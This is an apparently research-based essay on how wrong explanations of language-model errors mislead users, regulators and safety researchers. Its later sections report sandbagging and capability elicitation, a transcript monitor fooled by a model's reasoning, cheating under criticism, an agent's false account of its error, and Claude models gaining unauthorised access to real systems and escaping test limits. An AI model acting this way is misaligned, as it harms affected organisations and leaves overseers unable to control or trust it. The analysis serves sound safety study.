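### The case for keeping a false explanation that predicts well

Someone who uses a chatbot at work can't trace its circuits and mainly needs to know which answers to check. "It's just autocomplete" is useful for that. It suggests that a model copying a list of unusual surnames may replace one with a more common name, and that a model asked for a rare version of a task may do the usual version instead. The finding that a late MLP layer promotes a stock answer is more accurate, but it doesn't help this person decide what to check. A simple rule that is right most of the time may be more useful to them than a correct explanation they won't remember.

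Such a rule can stop working without warning. On the standard versions of the tasks, o1 no longer did much worse on rare tasks than on common ones, so a user who still followed the rule would have distrusted many correct answers. The word "just" also implies a limit on what models can do, but a model has done something nobody would have predicted from the idea of autocomplete. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) treats how to interpret AI reasoning as an open scientific question, but notes that in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open mathematical problem in one attempt.

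A user can keep the prediction without the false part. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, never that models can't do them. A user could likewise adopt the rule of checking answers more carefully when the task is rare or the right answer would look unusual. Lin recommends that any description of what a model can do also specify its tools and how it picks tokens. Those details let a user tell when the product has changed and the rule needs retesting.

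## What wrong explanations cost users and policymakers

A wrong explanation of a model's errors harms people only if they act on it and do worse as a result. Researchers have measured what people believe about language models and how badly people judge the models' answers, but have rarely shown that the beliefs cause the bad judgements.

In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge later fined them and their firm $5,000. The lawyer who did the research told the judge that he hadn't thought the website could make up cases. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. He seems to have relied on two folk explanations, that a chatbot looks things up and that it can report its own mistakes. But the judge was still deciding on a penalty when he testified, so the lawyer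 had a reason to present the error as an innocent misunderstanding.

### What people believe

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. Punya Mishra's blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses their data and reports that 45% thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, while 28% thought it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 21% chose a script of prewritten replies, and 6% thought a person writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing next-word guessing.

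The database answer is partly right, because models hold facts in their weights, although the weights contain no exact answer to look up. The blog post counts it as simply wrong, with guessing as the right answer.

Punya Mishra's blog suggests that people who picture a chatbot as a database will trust it too much. This is plausible, but none of the results it reports links that picture to trust. In a poll reported by Fortune (2024), only 8% of Americans thought chatbots' results were always or often based on facts. That would be surprising if most people who picture a chatbot as a database also trusted it.

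Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students why language models make things up. Fifty-two gave an explanation, though nine of them were unsure. Most comments blamed the way models generate text, and over 40% of those mentioned statistical prediction. Twenty comments blamed the training data, half of them because of gaps in it. Some students described the model as querying a database for the closest piece of data and answering from that. Others blamed badly worded prompts or a bug in the code, and one thought models make things up when tokens get very large.

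The researchers' own explanation is also open to question. They write that models can't recognise uncertainty at all, but signals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and affect whether the model answers. The researchers also recommend teaching students that models select the most probable next word instead of retrieving facts. Experiments on recall found that models do retrieve facts when choosing a word, so students would be replacing one partly true explanation with another.

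Some students checked answers by asking the same question again to see whether the answer changed. This should catch guesses, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, but it won't catch errors that a model repeats every time. More than half of the comments on spotting errors described no check, only a sense that the answer looked wrong.

CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, which draws on interviews in the United States and India, found that people say chatbots "think" and "read" because they lack other words for what the programs do. Critics worry that such language makes people trust AI too much. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 954 people, who read either humanlike or technical descriptions of fictitious AI systems. Overall, people were no more likely to trust a system described in human terms,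 although the type of product and the kind of humanlike language seemed to matter.

### Trusting wrong answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 301 people in the United States a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The table gives AUROC scores (random guessing gets 0.5) for the 122 participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations.

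| Model | People's ratings | The model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing the models' right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities separated them much better. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling the difference.

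The team also had the models start their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then selected the cases where the phrase matched the model's own probability. In these cases, people's ratings came closer to the model's real accuracy. Their own answers did not improve, probably because most of them didn't know the subject well enough to improve on the model's answer.

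These experiments measure misplaced trust, but they didn't test what participants believed about how models work, so they don't show that a wrong explanation caused it. Even someone who understood transformers perfectly would have had only the text to judge by.

A wrong explanation could still do harm indirectly. A developer who believes a model can't tell what it knows has no reason to look for the signal that helped these participants. However, showing users a model's confidence is only a partial solution. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

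Asking the model to explain its answer does not help much either. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both gave people something to check, whatever they believed about how the model worked.

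### Judging a model as if it were a person

Someone who can do university physics can usually do school arithmetic, and people tend to expect the same of a language model. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how this expectation can lead a more capable model to give its user more wrong answers. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. If its user learns this and uses it only for arithmetic, every answer is right. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If its user concludes that it can do all mathematics and asks equally often about each of the three topics, a third of the answers are wrong.

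To find out how people actually generalise, the team collected 18,972 examples. In each one, a participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions, and compared the predicted beliefs with the real performance of eight models. If $b$ is the belief that a model will be right, and $y$ is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one question is

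$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to wrong answers. An $\alpha$ of 1 represents someone who uses the model when the belief exceeds 50%, and an $\alpha$ of 99 represents someone who uses it only when the belief exceeds 99%.

After averaging and rescaling, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). At the 99% threshold, the score is roughly people's average doubt about wrong answers, so they would have given GPT-4's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. But the models differed little at that threshold, where the best score, from the much weaker Alpaca, was only 0.392.

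Vafa and colleagues came closer to measuring the harm done by a folk belief, since people seem to judge models by what they know about human abilities. For example, Llama 2 answered an economics question correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic, which people had expected it to get right. However, the participants were judging a hypothetical model, and the researchers calculated the consequences instead of observing them.

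*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, similarly found that people expected an AI to choose as people do, and in particular as they would themselves. People with more experience of AI did not predict its choices any better.

### Threats, tips and apologies

If a model were like an employee, a bonus or a threat might make it work harder. A social media post spread the idea of offering models tips. It inspired a test in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) of prompts that promised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 between $1 and $1,000 for a perfect response. In 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that models tend to do better when people threaten them.

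Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 3*, tested threatening the model and offering it tips on difficult multiple-choice questions, and found that neither generally had a significant effect on accuracy. Either could considerably raise or lower accuracy on individual questions, which may be why people who try a threat once and get a better answer become convinced that it works. The measured harm from this belief is small, since users mostly just write an unnecessary sentence.

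Repeated failure and criticism may do more harm than threats. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested what makes models cheat on tasks. Among the three models that cheated, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while threats of shutdown left it at 67%. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs to be replicated. If it is, a user who scolds a coding agent after every failed attempt makes it more likely to cheat on the next one.

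Apologies can also affect how people use a model. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates' chat histories and found that an apology from ChatGPT predicted increased use the following week better than any completed task did. A model can apologise fluently and still give a false account of its error, as Replit's coding agent did about the rollback. Apologies might therefore encourage people to keep using a tool that is no more reliable than before. This is conjecture, because the team studied how much students used ChatGPT and not whether its corrected answers were right.

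### Whether teaching helps

Learning how models work changes how people explain the models' errors. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had 162 first-year students at a Finnish university train a tiny language model in their web browsers. Before and after training it, the students explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. Mentions of misconceptions, such as a failed web search or a faulty translation from English, fell from 37 to 10. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%.

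Pope and Tedre treat this as progress, but there is little evidence that the explanation the students moved towards applies to leading commercial models. It was probably right for the students' own models, which had a few million parameters and were trained on very little text. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the students became better at spotting errors.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such lessons change behaviour. Its 274 participants either played the part of a language model being trained or watched a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to get them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or book a particular hotel.

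People who played the training game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by the chatbot, although the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%. In each of the three situations, including the appeal for charity, fewer of them gave in, so the game may have made people more cautious in general rather than better at recognising a bad request. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. Participants did not have to find factual errors.

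A different approach is to teach people where a model fails without explaining why. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people a set of exam questions and asked which ones they would use a model for. The participants then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting where it would fail, but the results varied greatly by subject.

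| Subject | Right before teaching (%) | Right after teaching (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13 | 87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 60 | 92 |
| Anatomy | 50 | 40 |
| Machine learning | 50 | 8 |
| Moral scenarios | 64 | 12 |

Where people got worse, they seem to have applied the descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit. An earlier study that used the same questions and descriptions found that teaching did not make people more accurate when they worked with the model. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may rightly distrust the model's answer and still not know the correct one.

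Changing how people work with a model may help more than changing what they believe about it. Lin describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a follow-up with the same cases, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources.

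### Does a model store personal data?

A policymaker's explanation of a model can determine which rules apply to it. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to see, correct and delete their personal data. These rights extend to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that language models do not contain personal data. According to the paper, a model does not keep its training text. It splits the text into tokens, and training produces numbers that represent relationships between them. The paper argues that a fragment of a name doesn't identify anyone, unlike an IP address, which can lead to a particular person. The commissioner concluded that storing a model does not itself count as processing personal data. On this view, people can demand access, correction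 or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself, and even unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a different position that December, writing in Opinion 28/2024 that information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model trained on personal data therefore counts as anonymous only if those people's data is very unlikely to be extracted directly from the model, and also very unlikely to appear in its answers, whether or not the user meant to obtain it. Authorities must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, and decide case by case. The Board also held that unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful.

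The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints about false output from ChatGPT. In April 2024, it complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong birthday for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it. The second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. ChatGPT had written that Holmen was in prison for murdering two of his children, and had mixed this with true details such as his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT was searching the web for such questions and no longer told the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

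### What recall research can settle

The Hamburg argument makes a mistake similar to one in the popular explanation of letter counting. A model does receive names in pieces, but that doesn't mean the pieces stay separate. In the models researchers have examined, early layers combine the pieces and add facts about the person. If a model reliably gives a person's correct birthday without looking it up, something in its weights connects that person with that date. But the weights don't contain a separate record that someone could find and delete, and an edit that changes the answer may leave the old information in place.

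These findings fit the Board's test better than Hamburg's, because the Board asks what people can extract from a model and how easily. They also show that the test is hard to apply, because even leading models contain facts that they don't output when asked directly. So a company can't show that its model holds nothing about someone just by asking it a few direct questions and getting no answer.

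Recall research can't settle what the law should count as personal data, or how much effort it is reasonable to expect from someone trying to extract it. Most experiments also use facts from Wikipedia or about well-known people, so they provide little evidence of how much a model retains about private individuals, such as someone whose name appeared once in its training text.

A model can invent a false birthday even if every birthday in its training text is correct, so there may be no stored falsehood to delete. The false part of the answer about Holmen may also have had no source, though nobody has published a trace of that answer. If so, noyb's fear that the falsehood remained in the model rests on the assumption that a model is a store of facts, which also leads other people to trust chatbots. Noyb's legal complaint does not depend on this assumption, because the output was false and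 concerned a real person, and the Hamburg commissioner also accepts that the GDPR covers output.

Later court decisions have not settled the matter. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case unrelated to AI, that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on who has reasonable means to identify the people concerned. This test also depends on what someone can do with the data.

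In two copyright rulings that November, courts reached opposite conclusions about whether models store the works they learn from. The High Court in London found that the image model Stable Diffusion did not, and so was not an infringing copy. A week later, a regional court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, since simple prompts could make them reproduce the lyrics. The courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, so both could be right about the facts before them.

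### What publishers' rules assume

Lin compares several academic publishers' AI policies, as they stood in April 2026, with how language models work. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) warns that these models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this assumes a model trained on language must be unscientific, when its reliability also depends on its tools and on how the author checks the result.

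SAGE, another publisher, warns that a model's knowledge may be out of date because its training ended in a particular year. That is true of the weights, but many products now search the web. The American Psychological Association (APA) says the company running an AI system will probably have access to whatever authors enter. Lin replies that this depends on the product, since some products store or reuse what people type and others don't.

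Lin shows that the reasons given in these policies are confused, but not that the confusion has done any damage. A bad reason can support a sensible rule, such as checking every reference. A study Lin cites found that about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required authors to disclose AI use. Few authors did, and AI-assisted writing was no less common in journals with a policy than in those without. A more accurate account of language models would probably not have changed this, because journals can't reliably tell who failed to disclose.

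### Court orders on invented citations

After *Mata v. Avianca*, some American judges ordered lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify how they had used it. Lin criticises orders that regulate "AI use" in general instead of the specific risk of invented sources. A general order may require a lawyer to report a harmless grammar checker. An invented case may also still get through if the lawyer discloses the AI and nobody looks the case up.

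A rule about the citations themselves would require the lawyer to confirm that every case exists and supports the argument. It would also catch a citation that a colleague made up or copied from an unreliable website. American federal courts already had a similar rule. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before they sign a filing, and the judge in *Mata* used it to impose the fine. Lin does not report measuring whether specific orders prevent more invented citations than general ones, so their advantage has been argued for but not yet shown.

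### How NIST explains confabulation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 to help organisations manage the risks of generative AI. The profile calls false statements by these models "confabulation" and describes them as a natural result of how the models are designed. Models approximate the statistical patterns of their training data, for example by predicting the next token, and this can produce false statements as well as true ones.

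NIST's explanation of confabulation is sound as an account of initial training, and it agrees with Kalai and colleagues' argument. But it leaves out the later training that makes a model answer or decline, so it can't explain why o4-mini almost never declined a factual question while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half. An official who knew only this explanation might think confabulation is a fixed property of the technology and never ask a developer how it rewards a model for admitting ignorance.

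The profile's practical advice is better than its explanation. Lin praises it for distinguishing between pretrained models, adapted models and deployed systems. Lin also praises it for asking organisations to document fine-tuning and connections to outside sources, and to monitor systems after release. The profile also advises organisations to check the sources and citations in a system's output. An organisation could follow all of this advice without any view on why models confabulate.

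### Rules that work without a mechanism

Policymakers can argue that they don't need to know how a model works to regulate what it does. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable without needing a theory of language models.

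This approach works when someone can check the result without too much time or expense and the rule makes a particular person or company answerable for it. A court can look up a citation, and an airline can compare a chatbot's answer with its own fare rules. The company can then use whatever fix works, and the rule doesn't go out of date when the technology changes.

The approach works less well when the result is hard to see. Holmen found the false story by asking ChatGPT about himself, but most people will never learn what a chatbot tells others about them. In such cases, regulators have to test the system in advance, and they need to know when errors are likely in order to choose good tests. A rule of thumb that predicts errors well may be enough for this.

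Regulators who order a change inside a model need to know how the model produced the error. If a regulator ordered a company to delete a false claim that the model had never stored, the company could comply by blocking that one sentence, and the model might still invent a different story about the same person. Correcting the training data would not help either if the data were already right. An order to stop the system from making unsupported accusations against named people would avoid both problems, but the regulator would have to decide how many prompts to test and whether to test the model with its web search switched off.

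## What wrong explanations cost safety researchers

Safety researchers also rely on explanations of errors when they test models and try to correct them. When a model fails a test of dangerous knowledge, they have to judge whether it lacks the knowledge or only failed to show it. When a model misbehaves, they need to know why before they can choose a repair or decide how worried to be. No study appears to have measured the consequences of such misjudgements, but several show how easily researchers can make them.

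### Abilities that a test can miss

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the test drew out everything the model can do. Expression failures show that a test may miss some abilities, since probes could often recover the right count from models that wrote the wrong one. A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

To study sandbagging, researchers train a model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password. They know how well the model does with the password, so they can measure how much of the hidden ability another method brings back:

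$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the method} - \text{locked accuracy}}{\text{honest accuracy} - \text{locked accuracy}}$$

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied eleven such models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They set each model's internal activity along one direction to a value typical of honest answers, which recovered 94 to 101% of the gap between the locked and honest scores. If a model scored 70% when honest and 25% when locked, recovering 94% of the gap would raise its score to about 67%.

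Ordinary steering often failed on these models. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the activity was close to its honest value. A researcher who steered a model only moderately and saw no improvement could wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden ability.

Further training recovers about as much. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted method and says it needs only a few correct examples. But training might teach the ability instead of uncovering it. This is less of a concern with the method of Le and colleagues, because a direction they found with school science questions also restored answers on a test of hazardous knowledge. The school questions did not contain those answers, so the model must already have held them.

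A test can also understate what an ordinary model can do. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive, turn-based games. Both models scored below 1%, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, attributed this to three kinds of reasoning error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

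The foundation may have been right about the older models, but those models' errors soon proved not to be a lasting limit of language models. The difference of nearly 30 points between the two setups also shows that a low score can have causes outside the model, although the adapted setup may have done part of the task for the model.

### Errors that more reasoning does not remove

Models do better with letters, sums and facts when they reason before answering, so researchers might check whether a model really lacks an ability by letting it reason at length. This check works less well for pictures.

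*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with repeated attempts they could solve every family. But on average they got only 85.8% of the families right every time.

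To pass a family, a model has to answer all four variants correctly four times each. Suppose its errors were random slips, equally likely on every question. With a probability $p$ of being right on each try, it would pass a share $p^{16}$ of the families:

$$0.96^{16} \approx 0.52 \qquad 0.98^{16} \approx 0.72$$

The measured average is well above this range, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families of questions. The leading models are persistently weak on these questions, though they sometimes answer them correctly.

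*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 73% of wrong answers on the exam to visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text and symbols. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on other visual tasks, and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Artificial Analysis's *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports that models often get questions about scientific images wrong even after inspecting the images extensively.

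These categories describe the models' mistakes but don't explain what happened inside the models. A model that miscounts coffee mugs may have missed one, or it may have represented them all and then written the wrong number, as models do with lists. Reasoning greatly reduced the errors with lists but had only a small effect on those with pictures, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the picture errors come from perception.

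Whether safety researchers should care more about a model's best or worst performance depends on the risk. A dangerous ability may need to work only once. If a model completes a harmful task on 20% of independent attempts, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

A model that monitors other models has to work nearly every time. An accuracy of 97% on single attempts may not be enough, especially if the errors always occur on the same kind of case.

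### When a repair doesn't transfer

Two models can show the same fault for different reasons, so a repair that works on one may fail on the other. Le and colleagues found that sandbagging models had different directions in their internal activity depending on whether they underperformed because of a prompt, further training or reinforcement learning (training by reward). A researcher therefore couldn't assume that a direction found in one kind of model would work in another.

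A plausible cause can also turn out to be the wrong one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to stop Llama 3.3 70B from underperforming on a test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers steered the model along directions related to whether it was being tested. Directions taken from probes had hardly any effect, and the researchers suspect that the model doesn't use those signals when it underperforms. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder restored some of its performance, but may only have added noise. A simple addition to the prompt worked best, though the researchers doubt that it would be enough in more realistic cases.

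A more serious example comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them.

Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. One monitor, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, flagged about 1% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning described the systems as simulated. When the team removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

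Hiding the reasoning from the monitor could keep the monitor from being misled, but it could also remove the only warning of harm. In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The monitor did not flag the model's actions or their results, so it would probably have missed the incident without the reasoning. That failure looks the same as the one in which the reasoning misled the monitor. Interventions on counting and sign errors were similarly unreliable across models, but those errors do less harm than a monitor missing an attack.

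These results each come from a single incident, so they can't show which version of the monitor would work better overall. Running both versions might catch more cases but also raise more false alarms.

### Seeing a scheme where there is an error

When a model does something harmful, it may have misread the situation, pursued its task too eagerly, or followed an aim of its own. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that their field has been too quick to conclude that models have hidden aims. They compare research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend, with earlier attempts to teach apes language.

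The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. This looked like an invented name, but nobody had established how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unintentionally prompting Nim's correct signs. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published.

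Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including a reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and language that assumes intent. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of its chess games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though a model that is bad at chess makes unexpected moves too.

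They make a similar criticism of early sandbagging experiments, in which researchers told or trained the models to underperform. The results could just mean that models follow instructions. The password experiments have a similar limitation, since they show that researchers can recover a hidden ability but not that models hide abilities unprompted.

In response to objections, Summerfield and colleagues argue that a single alarming example isn't enough, however bad the worst case, because it shows what is possible but not whether it will happen again. They compare it to a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out, which may be a habit of cheating or one mistake. They also argue that researchers shouldn't accept weaker evidence of scheming just because the consequences could be catastrophic, since letting the stakes change how they assess evidence leads to groupthink.

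That answer is right about the assessment, but researchers can still take precautions against something they think is unlikely. If a precaution costs $c$ and would prevent a loss of $L$, it is worthwhile when the probability of a hidden aim satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

When a loss would be 200 times as large as the burden of preventing it, a probability $p$ above 0.5% is enough to justify the precaution. Researchers can therefore act early without exaggerating the evidence, and they can use an honest estimate of $p$ to decide which precautions to drop.

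Summerfield and colleagues also object that many experiments use contrived scenarios that push a model towards misconduct. The objection applies less to Anthropic's incidents, because nobody set out to provoke an attack on a real organisation. But the models had been told to hack something, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use.

### How Anthropic tested the explanations

Anthropic first reported three of the incidents on 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures than to misconduct, because the models had repeatedly written that the systems were simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September. Like a user who accepts a chatbot's explanation of its own error, it had relied solely on the models' statements as evidence of what they believed, and it said it should have been more cautious.

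For the new assessment, the team showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time. They judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said so in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, so inability doesn't explain the error.

The team then replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. The table shows how some of the changes affected the models' behaviour.

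| Model | What the team changed | What it measured | Without the change (%) | With the change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | Acted outside the exercise | about 45 | about 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | Acted against the company's system | 69 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the company's system | 69 | 23 |
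| Research model | Made the company look fictitious | Stopped within ten actions | 5.5 | 0 |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the systems were real | Stopped within ten actions | 14 | 100 |

The comparison in the last row is with a neutral statement in the same place.

The three models' behaviour needed different explanations. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real company's system, but it assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When the team asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. This looks like over-eager obedience. The research model tested whether the systems were real and drew the wrong conclusion. It read the evidence in a way that favoured continuing, but it was willing to give up when the team offered an approved way to do so.

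Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. If the model had only been confused, better evidence that the target was real should have made it stop more often. In the replays shown in the table, adding such evidence raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued just as often. If it had wanted to harm real organisations, a plain statement that it had reached a real system should not have stopped it. That statement always stopped the original attack, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

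Momentum explains part of this behaviour. When the team reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to access, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last in its context, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns followed the reminder.

Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. It found no sign that they had other goals, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done. The replays are better evidence for this than the models' own statements, because replays compare behaviour under different conditions, as Summerfield and colleagues recommend. However, Anthropic was judging its own products and relied heavily on language models to classify the results. METR, an independent evaluator, has also agreed to investigate the incidents.

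### What internal evidence has added

Summerfield and colleagues say that an agent deceives only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. Researchers who could reliably read a model's internal activity could check directly whether it has such a picture.

Anthropic tried two methods on Mythos 5. The first measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word. Activity typical of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the systems as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The second, a natural language autoencoder, turns internal activity into text. In 44 of 234 actions where the model wrote that the systems were simulated, the autoencoder's text suggested that the systems were real.

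This may mean that the model's activity contained doubts it did not write down. But the differences are small, and natural language autoencoders can invent details. In some descriptions, the model was building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that these may simply reflect the text the model was writing, an argument that its situation was simulated. The company calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own.

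So far, internal evidence has helped researchers assess capability more than intent. In the password experiments, the researchers knew what the models were hiding and could check whether an intervention recovered it. Nobody has a similar known answer for checking what Mythos 5 represented as true during the incident.

### Dismissing a tendency as a glitch

Researchers who are careful not to see intent in every error may make the opposite mistake and treat a lasting tendency as an accident. The misconfiguration was an accident, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened without it. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe, but it can't show how the models would behave if similar conditions became more common.

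The team built simulated versions of the exercise in which the only solution was outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In coding tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. A one-off misreading would not recur this often or in such different tasks.

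These rates probably overstate the risk in normal use, because the program that ran the hacking simulations was designed to provoke misconduct. Also, whenever the models did severe harm, they wrote, correctly, that the systems or people involved were fake.

Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier reports on its models, but its tests before release did not lead it to expect misconduct this severe. It has not found a single root cause in training, but more training on aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning in new tests. Treating the problem as a tendency of the model has therefore already suggested a repair that fixing the internet connection could not provide.

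An anecdote can also make a model look safer than it is. During its incident, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped. Someone who read only that transcript could overestimate how reliably the model stops. When Anthropic replayed the same moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.
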